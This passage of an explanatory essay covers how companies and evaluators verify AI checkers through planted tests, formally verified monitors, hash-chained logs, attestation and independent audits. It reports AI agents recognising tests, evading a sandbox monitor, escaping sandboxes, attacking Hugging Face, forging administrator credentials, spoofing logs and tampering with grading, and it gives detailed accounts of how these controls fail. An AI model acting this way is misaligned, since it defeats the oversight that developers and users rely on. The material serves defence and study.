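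Testing in bulk suits a model better than a person. At 3.3 seconds per judgment, the time Wu and colleagues measured, a model can judge 300 cases in about 17 minutes, so the company can run the whole set whenever the provider changes the version. Planting five cases a week would take more than a year to reach 300, and by then the early results might describe a model that is no longer in use. Weekly planting is still useful for detecting a large rise in the miss rate. If a change raises the rate from 1% to 20%, five cases a week will produce about one miss a week instead of one every twenty weeks.

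As in Anthropic's experiment, a barrier after the checker has to stop any planted order that the checker approves, or the company will pay for desks it doesn't need. As a second precaution, the supplier in the planted order could be an account that the company owns. Staff can start to assume that an alarm is only a test, so they should learn which cases were planted only after they have responded.

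Tests of agents carry larger risks, because an agent can act outside the test. AISI accidentally gave one model a cybersecurity task that was impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

### Models that recognize tests

A planted test is informative only if the checker treats it like a real case, but AI models have become good at recognizing tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

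In one of these tests, run before the model's release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of the findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes how Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the American level within a few months.

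The 96% figure measures how often the model considered the possibility that it was being tested. It doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result, or that it can tell tests from real work. Showing that it can tell them apart would require knowing how often it has the same thought during real work. If that rate were also 96%, the thought wouldn't help distinguish the two. There is some evidence that models mistake real situations for tests. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It had also reasoned this way in the original incident, where the people were real.

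Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring the effect. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked its belief that it was in a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no indication of how the belief changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. A company needs that information to interpret a checker's test results, because a checker that is more careful in tests has a higher miss rate in real work than the tests suggest.

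The few direct measurements have given mixed results. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose had opposite effects.

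In a smaller experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one sentence to a task to tell the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They may also fit with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added sentence told the model what the benchmark measured as well as that it was being tested.

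The statistics above can mislead if a checker recognizes planted orders. Suppose it recognizes 270 of the 300 and takes special care with those. Only the other 30 then reflect its usual care, so even if it catches all 300, the upper bound on its miss rate in real work rises from 1% to 9.5%. An AI checker that reads one order at a time has far fewer clues than an agent exploring a simulated company for hours, so it may recognize fewer tests than these studies of agents suggest. None of the studies measured how often checkers recognize tests.

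AISI's findings also include what is in effect a planted test of a monitor. The researchers told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, so they knew the monitor should flag every attempt. The monitor saw only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, according to 凤凰网科技, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and it comes from a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated steps. A company should therefore retest its monitor when the agent changes, even if the monitor stays the same.

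### Making the tests harder to recognize

Recognising a test mostly casts doubt on a checker's good results. A checker that approves a bad order in a test has still shown a real weakness, so a company can act on the failure straight away. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks the scene is simulated.

The simplest way to make a planted order more realistic is to start from a real one and change a single detail, such as the delivery address. The order then has the usual prices, spelling mistakes and time of day, so only the changed detail can reveal that it was planted. This works well for testing a checker at a gateway. Realistic tests are much harder to make for long tasks, where the tester has to invent a whole company with old emails and half-finished projects.

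The company can also replay real past orders to the checker when it now knows their outcomes. Mistakes do no harm because the orders were settled long ago. Replays can also help show whether the checker recognizes when it is being tested. If its decisions on the same orders differ between the replay and live use by more than its ordinary randomness explains, it is treating the two situations differently. However, the company knows the right answer only for orders that somebody investigated, so a replay leaves out the bad orders that nobody noticed.

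Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators should also have access to a model's internals, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Later outcomes are the one kind of evidence that doesn't depend on keeping the checker from recognizing a test. The company can audit a random sample of approved orders, or wait for disputed invoices and complaints. Audits alone reveal little about the checker when bad orders are rare. If 0.5% of orders are bad and the checker misses a fifth of them, about one approved order in a thousand is bad, and an audit of 300 will find nothing 74% of the time. Even if the checker stopped no bad orders at all, the audit would find nothing 22% of the time. Planted tests avoid this problem because the company can include as many bad orders as it needs.

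Outcomes are more useful as a check on the planted tests. Suppose the checker misses 1% of planted bad orders. Over a year it stops 185 real ones, and invoices and complaints reveal another 15 that it missed. The real miss rate that year was at least 15 in 200, or 7.5%. Either the planted orders were easier to catch than the real ones or the checker recognized them as tests, and the company should stop relying on the 1% until it knows which.

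## Checkers simple enough to verify and records that show tampering

If a checker stops all 300 planted orders, its miss rate is probably below 1%, but only for orders like those. If the checker is a small enough program, people can also prove how it behaves on every possible input. The engineering reply to the oversight regress is to make such a program the last overseer in the chain. It resembles the tyre spikes in Hurwicz's car park but can enforce more complicated rules.

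### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even if some of them were trying to break in. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed that every attempt by a program to use a file or device should go through one component, the reference monitor, which checks whether the program has permission. The component has to meet three requirements:

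1. The system always invokes it, so no request can go around it.
2. Nobody can tamper with it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The purchasing company's gateway fails the first requirement if the agent can order desks by emailing the supplier, and the second if the agent can edit the file that holds its spending limit. The third requirement, that the gateway be simple enough to examine completely, addresses the regress of overseers. A complete examination gives the company grounds to believe that the gateway meets the other two requirements, so it doesn't need another overseer to check them.

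In their survey, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) define certifying a protection mechanism as checking its accuracy, correctness and completeness. They also advise designers to be sceptical of any shortcut that stores the result of an earlier check, so concern about stale authorization is about fifty years old.

A language model can't meet the third requirement, because it has billions of parameters and nobody can work out what it would do with every possible order. But a company can let a model do the difficult work and use a small program to make the final decision, as Progent does with its solver.

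### What a proof covers

Cedar, a language for access rules that Amazon released as open source in 2023, has a checker with proven properties. The purchasing company could write one rule that permits orders from approved suppliers up to a total of $5,000, and another that forbids buying anything except equipment. Cedar's developers proved that the checker refuses every request that no rule permits, and that one matching "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules.

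Another of their proofs concerns the validator, a program that checks rules before anyone uses them. The validator is needed because Cedar skips any rule that produces an error. If the rule against other purchases reads an order's category, and an order arrives without one, Cedar ignores the rule and the order may go through. The validator rejects rules that read a possibly missing field without first testing for it. The proof shows that accepted rules don't fail this way if requests have the declared form. A few other errors remain possible, such as arithmetic that exceeds the largest number Cedar can store.

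All these proofs are about a model of Cedar written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Companies run a separate, faster program written in Rust. The developers rely on tests to check whether this program matches the model, running both on many of the same random inputs and comparing the answers. Craig Disselkoen and colleagues reported in 2024 that the proofs had exposed four bugs in the validator and random testing had exposed 21 more in various parts of Cedar.

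seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which keeps programs apart and controls how they communicate. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its 8,700 lines of C code behave as a mathematical specification requires. Later proofs covered the compiled machine code on some processors and showed that a program can change only the data it has permission to change. If the company ran its decision point and its agent in separate compartments on seL4, the agent could not use a flaw in the kernel to overwrite the spending limit.

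The proof doesn't cover the decision point, which is an ordinary program running on top of the kernel. It assumes that the hardware works as documented, and the 2009 version also assumed that the compiler, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. The proof applies only to certain processors and settings.

A program called Isabelle checked the proof, passing every step through a small core that many people have studied. People still have to judge whether the specification describes what they want, and the 2009 specification is about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the C code. The proof took around 20 person-years, including work on tools. AI models can now write machine-checked proofs, so the work required is probably falling, and nobody has to trust the model because the small core checks its proofs.

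None of this checks whether $5,000 is the right limit. If finance meant to write $1,000, even a perfectly verified checker will approve the $3,000 desk order every time.

### One-time verification at the top of the chain

A proof is one-time setup, which often works badly for agents because they encounter new web pages and take on new tasks every day. It works better for a small checker because the company can keep the checker unchanged.

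A proof holds only while the code, settings and hardware match those in the proof. seL4's developers rerun the proofs when they change the code, so they notice if a change breaks one. Assumptions about the outside world are harder to recheck. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that let one program infer another's data from tiny differences in timing. seL4's proofs had excluded leaks through timing, so they remained correct, but anyone relying on them to keep secrets on an affected processor needed new protection.

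OpenAI takes a stricter view in its technical report on a break-in by its own agents: "It is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once." It argues that production systems change quickly and that several changes that look harmless can combine to create a security gap. OpenAI therefore has AI agents attack its systems continuously to test whether the guarantees still hold. This makes sense for a research network with thousands of changing parts. For a frozen checker of a few thousand lines, the company mainly has to confirm that the verified version is still running and that no change elsewhere has created a way to bypass it.

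### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

The break-in began during tests of how well several OpenAI models could attack software. The tests ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but agents could install software through a shared service hosted by OpenAI, which could reach the internet. Since May, agents had used this service to leave notes for one another, and some had found ways to get online through it. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

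METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined the episode on OpenAI's premises, under terms that let OpenAI redact non-public information. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents were mostly trying to pass the test. To prove a successful attack, they had to submit secret data called a flag, and within hours they found a way to generate it without attacking anything. But because of a public paper about the test, they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. METR describes hundreds of agents working on ways to replace the target software, alter the logs or tamper with the grading. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that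 the company's grader never made this check, so the work gained the agents nothing.

On 19 July, agents turned to the systems that ran the tests. METR's investigation didn't cover that day, so the account comes only from OpenAI. Agents using another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind. They used it to issue themselves administrator credentials, then took control of a research cluster that supported the sandboxes. Revoking their old credentials would not have stopped them, because anyone with the signing key can make new ones. A later OpenAI statement, quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), adds that five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

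Evaluation settings and grading code are part of the check on a model. If an agent can change them, a good score may reflect its changes rather than its ability, and the evaluator can't tell which.

OpenAI's controls failed all three of Anderson's requirements. The network controls refused a direct connection to the internet, but they were not always invoked, because the agents got the shared service to make requests for them. The controls weren't safe from tampering, because the agents could reach the systems that managed their own sandboxes. The boundary also depended on a large commercial package manager, which had flaws nobody knew about and was far too complex to analyse completely. All three failures stem from the agents sharing services and credentials with the systems that confined them.

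OpenAI is addressing this by adding technical controls to stop a workload from changing its own network boundary. It also places high-risk code behind two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. The purchasing company could do the equivalent by keeping the spending limit on a system for which the agent has no credentials, and by giving the gateway's administrators accounts that no agent's software can use.

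Separation can't make people act on what a monitor finds. A security tool flagged unusual activity on 27 June, and responders traced it to the tests and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to the shared service. It rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day. OpenAI believes the monitor it now uses to read models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, though OpenAI improved its monitoring with this incident in mind.

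The logs resisted tampering better. OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but none affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Greenblatt (2026), who worked on the METR investigation, reports that agents altered some logs within their reach but weren't seen editing the source record of the transcripts. Yet METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated had been spoofed in places, all on a small scale. In a spoofed tool call, the agent appears to run one command while a different one runs. Both findings may be true, because an unaltered record can still describe something that didn't happen. The safest place to record an action is therefore the system where it takes effect, which for a desk order is the payment system rather than the agent's transcript.

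### A chain of three entries

Even if an agent can't alter its logs, the people who run them may be able to. An administrator who approved a bad order, for example, might want to change the record afterwards. A tamper-evident log lets others detect such a change, though it can't prevent it.

The log uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint is computed from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

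h_n = H(h_(n−1), entry_n).

A toy version multiplies the previous fingerprint by seven, adds the amount of the new order, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so its calculation starts from zero. The last column shows what happens if someone later changes the chair order from $800 to $300.

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
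| Monitors, $1,680 | 7 × 0 + 1,680 = 1,680 | 680 | 680 |
| Chairs, $800 | 7 × 680 + 800 = 5,560 | 560 | 060 |
| Desks, $3,000 | 7 × 560 + 3,000 = 6,920 | 920 | 420 |

An auditor who wrote down 920 can recompute the chain, get 420 and conclude that someone has changed the log. The auditor needs to keep only the last number, because it depends on every entry before it.

The toy function is easy to fool. Changing the chairs to $1,800 also gives 560, since only the last three digits count. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible fingerprints, so finding a matching forgery by trial and error is impractical.

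A stronger function doesn't help if the administrator can replace the whole log. They could change the chairs to $300, recompute every later fingerprint and present a consistent chain that ends in 420. The auditor can detect the forgery only by having the original 920 somewhere the administrator can't reach. From 1995, Surety, a document-timestamping company, printed a fingerprint every week in the *New York Times*, so anyone rewriting its records would also have had to alter the printed copies. Entries made since the last published fingerprint remain unprotected. If the auditor collects a fingerprint every night, the administrator can still rewrite the day's orders until that night's collection.

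The chain also can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If the gateway recorded the desks as chairs, the log preserves the mistake. The log also doesn't reveal a purchase that nobody entered, so someone still has to compare the log's entries with bank statements and deliveries.

### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

To confirm that one order is in a long chain, an auditor has to recompute every later entry. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes this much faster by combining fingerprints in pairs. With four entries whose fingerprints are a, b, c and d, the log computes

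ab = H(a, b), cd = H(c, d), root = H(ab, cd).

To show a supplier that its order b is in the log, the operator sends the fingerprints a and cd. The supplier computes ab from a and b, combines it with cd, and compares the result with the published root. It never sees the other orders. In a log of a million entries, the proof takes about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A similar short proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

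The best-known use of such trees is to protect the web. Browsers rely on companies called certificate authorities to vouch that a website is genuine. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, which records certificates in public logs as authorities issue them. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but doing so in secret is much harder.

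A dishonest operator can still keep two trees. For example, the purchasing company could show its auditor a log without the desk order and show the supplier a log that includes it. Each log would have a valid root and pass every test its reader can run. The auditor and the supplier would discover the difference only by comparing roots, and they may never speak to each other.

Outside witnesses do the comparing for them. A witness remembers the last root it signed, and signs a new one only if the operator proves that the new tree extends the old one. Readers reject any root without enough signatures. Suppose there are n witnesses, f of them are dishonest, and a root needs k signatures. Two conflicting logs need 2k signatures in all. Each honest witness will sign for only one of the logs, while a dishonest one may sign for both, so the operator can collect at most n + f. The deception is therefore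 impossible if

2k > n + f.

With five witnesses and four required signatures, the operator can't deceive readers in this way even if two witnesses are dishonest. With three required signatures, one dishonest witness is enough for the deception to succeed. But under the stricter rule, the log can't publish a new root when two witnesses are offline.

Witnesses are overseers too, but their job is simple. They only run a short program that compares fingerprints, and they don't need to read the orders or judge whether they were sensible. This is about as close as an outside organization can get to meeting Anderson's third requirement. Their independence from the operator matters most, because five witnesses that all run on the operator's own cloud account provide no more protection than one.

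### Attestation

A verified gateway protects the company only if it is the program that is running. In the July incident, agents stored their own software under the name of a trusted test target. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it, but a system that fetches software by name can receive a substitute. Fetching software by its fingerprint instead allows the system to detect the swap.

Attestation extends this to a machine that someone else controls. Suppose the ordering system wants to know whether the decision point is the version that people verified:

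1. When the chip maker builds the processor, it gives the processor a secret key and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the decision point starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads into a protected area of memory.
3. The ordering system sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old message.
4. The processor signs the fingerprint, the random number and a fresh public key that the decision point has just created.
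5. The ordering system checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of the verified version.
6. If everything matches, the ordering system accepts decisions signed with the fresh key.

The fingerprint identifies the compiled program, but people usually examine the source code, so someone has to show that the program was compiled from that code. In 2025, Daniel Hugenroth and colleagues proposed compiling the program on attested hardware too. In their tests, this added 42 seconds to start-up and made compiling take 14% longer.

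*Attestable Audits*, published in 2025 by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, applies attestation to AI testing. A developer may not want to hand its model to an auditor, and an auditor may not want to reveal the test questions, because the developer could train on them. In this system, the model and the questions go into a protected environment, which runs the test and signs the score along with fingerprints of both. A reader of the score can confirm which model was tested on which questions, without either side seeing the other's secrets. The prototype tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on standard question sets.

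The protection usually slows the model down only slightly. Marcin Chrapek and colleagues measured the slowdown for Llama 2 models in 2025. On ordinary processors with protected memory, words produced per second fell by less than 10%, and delays rose by less than 20%. On Nvidia's H100 graphics processors, output fell by 4% to 8%, and by less with larger workloads. At 8%, an audit that normally takes ten hours would take about 52 minutes longer. These measurements cover only the protected hardware, not the whole audit system, but they suggest that speed is no longer a good reason to avoid using such hardware.

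A signed score doesn't show that the questions were good, or that the developer gives its customers the model that was tested. Confirming which model customers get requires attestation of the model that serves them as well. Attestation also doesn't reveal flaws. The shared service in the July incident could have passed every attestation in June, because its weaknesses were part of the genuine software.

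This check, too, happens only once. The processor takes the fingerprint when the software loads, so an attacker who takes over the program later may leave the fingerprint unchanged. Restarting the decision point each night from the verified copy limits how long such a takeover can last. An agent's memory and the web pages it reads also arrive after loading, and they strongly affect its behaviour, so a fingerprint of the starting software is much weaker evidence for an agent than for a fixed rule checker.

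Finally, attestation depends on the chip maker's key. A maker that leaked its keys, or signed false ones under pressure from a government, could make any software look like the verified version. Even an honest maker may fail to protect the keys inside its chips. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data travelling between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and could then forge attestations.

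The attack requires physical access to the server, so it is a modest risk for a company that rents machines in a large cloud provider's guarded buildings. The risk is serious when an AI developer has to prove something about a model running in its own data centre, because the developer has the access, the equipment and possibly a reason to cheat. The signature is then weak evidence unless someone the developer doesn't control can inspect the machines.

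## Verification by outsiders

An outside inspection can also be weak evidence. Suppose the vendor of the purchasing company's checking model hires an inspector and sends the company a favourable certificate. The company can't tell how much to trust the certificate until it knows the terms the inspector worked under.

### Five parts of independence

Five questions cover most of those terms:

1. Who pays the verifier?
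2. Who chooses it?
3. What may it see?
4. What may it publish?
5. Who can dismiss it, and what happens if they do?

A verifier that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Even when the work is unpaid, a developer can invite a verifier it expects to be sympathetic. If the developer selects which documents the verifier sees, the verifier may miss whatever was left out. Even a verifier with full access can't help customers if it isn't allowed to publish anything. The possibility of dismissal can also influence a verifier's decisions, even when no one has tried to dismiss it.

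Strength in one part of an outside check doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, an unpaid inspector who sees only one prepared folder is less useful to the purchasing company than a paid inspector who can search the whole building.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR took no payment for its August inquiry into the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI invited them, set the dates they could investigate and could redact anything that wasn't public. OpenAI's planned fixes were outside the inquiry's scope.

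OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of an intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. METR then traced a random sample of 100 messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, and estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This is a good way to test whether records are complete without relying on the company's word. METR still had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had redacted the transcripts, although it found no sign of redaction.

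METR's investigators couldn't read all the transcripts themselves. A transcript of two million tokens (the word fragments that models process) contains about 1.5 million words and takes about 100 hours to read. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take one person about 65 years to read full-time. So METR, which was independent of OpenAI, gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. These analysis agents missed data and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. METR couldn't rule out that the analysis agents had misled it on purpose.

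OpenAI limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR reports that the redactions removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where it says otherwise. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected its judgment in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR stands by its findings, but any verifier that companies can choose not to invite back will have this worry.

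METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

### The redacted assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers.

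Anthropic invited METR, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR is funded by donations and took no fee, but it received free tokens. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models.

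METR's main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The published benchmark scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, but different assumptions produced estimates from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR's firmer conclusion also depends on evidence that readers can't examine, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

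METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason for the redactions, which were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic used its redaction powers and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The published assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, which is much better than having a redacted report that looks complete.

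Access to private documents still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was only just below two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

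A committee of the UK House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Anthropic refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepts that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and calls this a trade-off. The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). Byrne argued that a reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

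Anthropic's reason is plausible, because publishing a technique that speeds up AI research would help competitors accelerate too. But the same redactions protect the company's lead, and outsiders can't tell which of them are necessary for safety. Byrne's proposal would let someone outside the company and METR see the redacted material. The committee would probably need a technical adviser to understand it, and that adviser would also have to be independent of Anthropic.

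### A government tester without a right of entry

AISI depends on companies in fewer ways than METR does. Taxpayers fund it, and it belongs to a government department, so a developer can't cut its budget. It also publishes reports on its own failures, including the cyber tests of July 2026. Anthropic published a separate assessment of the same events, so readers could compare the two.

But AISI can't make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but notes that its access depends on the companies' goodwill. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had done so.

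The institute's early access to models also depends on the US government. Later that month, the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By 11 October the administration had reversed its request that developers withhold models from the institute before release, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI then tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. The institute lost and regained early access in about a month, though its own powers and competence had not changed.

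The European Commission has stronger legal powers. Under the EU AI Act it can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them itself or through independent experts, and fine a developer that refuses access. Its enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. However, it also needs staff to use that access, and METR and AISI have had more practice at this work.

### Whether staff may talk to the evaluator

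An evaluator often needs an employee to say which records exist. METR spoke with nine OpenAI researchers during its August inquiry, partly to find out how the company had put its datasets together. If employees fear losing their jobs for answering such questions, an evaluator can have permission to see many records and still not know which ones to ask for.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

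The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Parts of both accounts could be true. An employee can break a reasonable rule about confidential information while talking to an evaluator the company has approved, and a dismissal for that reason can still frighten colleagues who have done nothing wrong. To judge who is right, an outsider would need to see the rule, the messages and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

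A company can prevent much of this uncertainty by agreeing beforehand what its staff may tell an evaluator. The agreement could let staff answer any question within the inquiry's scope, bind the evaluator to confidentiality, and leave disputes about publication until later. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. That list doesn't include outside evaluators, so a researcher who takes such a concern to METR can't count on the same protection.

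### AVERI's levels of assurance

METR negotiated different terms at OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the two results hard to compare. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI aims to make such audits regular and comparable. It develops standards and policy but does not conduct audits itself.

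In *Frontier AI Auditing*, also from January 2026, Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification with deep, secure access to non-public information. Auditors would check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the developer is. A thorough audit could therefore give strong assurance that a company's practices are poor.

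At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At higher levels, they have more access and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth level, verification is continuous and designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The upper levels need methods that still require research.

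METR's two inquiries fall well short of the fourth level because they relied on records the companies supplied, and METR's access ended. Tamper-evident logs and attestation could help auditors rely less on a company's own claims, but neither would show that the company had disclosed every relevant system.

AVERI's levels are still a proposal, and no regulator requires them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Without an agreed level of assurance, a company could keep that pledge with either a two-day visit or a year-long audit. In October, Anthropic also began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

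### Licensed verifiers and California's SB 813

California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have the state license private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to assess AI developers. Early versions of the bill encouraged developers to take part by offering those who obtained certification some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

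The licence is a partial check on the verifier. Under an early version, each organization would have had to explain how it would assess risk and stay independent of the industry. The state could have withdrawn the licence if the organization lost its independence, failed to follow its plan or used methods that technical progress had made obsolete. This last ground resembles Shajari's rule that evidence stops counting when conditions change, but it applies to the overseer.

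The legal protection is also the plan's main weakness. If developers can choose among several licensed organizations and every certificate carries the same protection, they have a reason to choose the most lenient organization. The state could assign verifiers at random, or publish how often the systems each verifier certifies later cause harm. But severe accidents are rare, so it could take years of records to tell a careful verifier from a lax one.

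The legislature didn't pass SB 813 in 2025, and any bill from that two-year session that hadn't passed by 31 August 2026 has lapsed. California has not licensed any such organization.

### When EU law requires a new assessment

The EU AI Act specifies when high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, need a new assessment. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including those for risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight.

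The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. A change counts as substantial if it happens after the system goes on the market or into use, the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment, and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented don't count.

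An agent that buys desks would not normally be high-risk. If a company used the same agent to rank job applicants, the agent's purpose would change and the company could take on a provider's duties. A recruitment firm that replaces the model inside an applicant-screening system may not need a new assessment if the first one covered the replacement and set out how to test it. The firm probably does need one if the replacement was unplanned and makes the system less accurate for some applicants.

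The provider is usually the first to judge whether a change is substantial, which can be hard when small changes accumulate. The provider also assesses its own system for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, so even an up-to-date assessment may not be independent. Outside bodies have a larger role in some biometric systems and in products that already need outside certification.

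Under the original Act, most high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments moved that date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. Providers don't have to carry out these reassessments until the date that applies to them.

### Who audits the auditors

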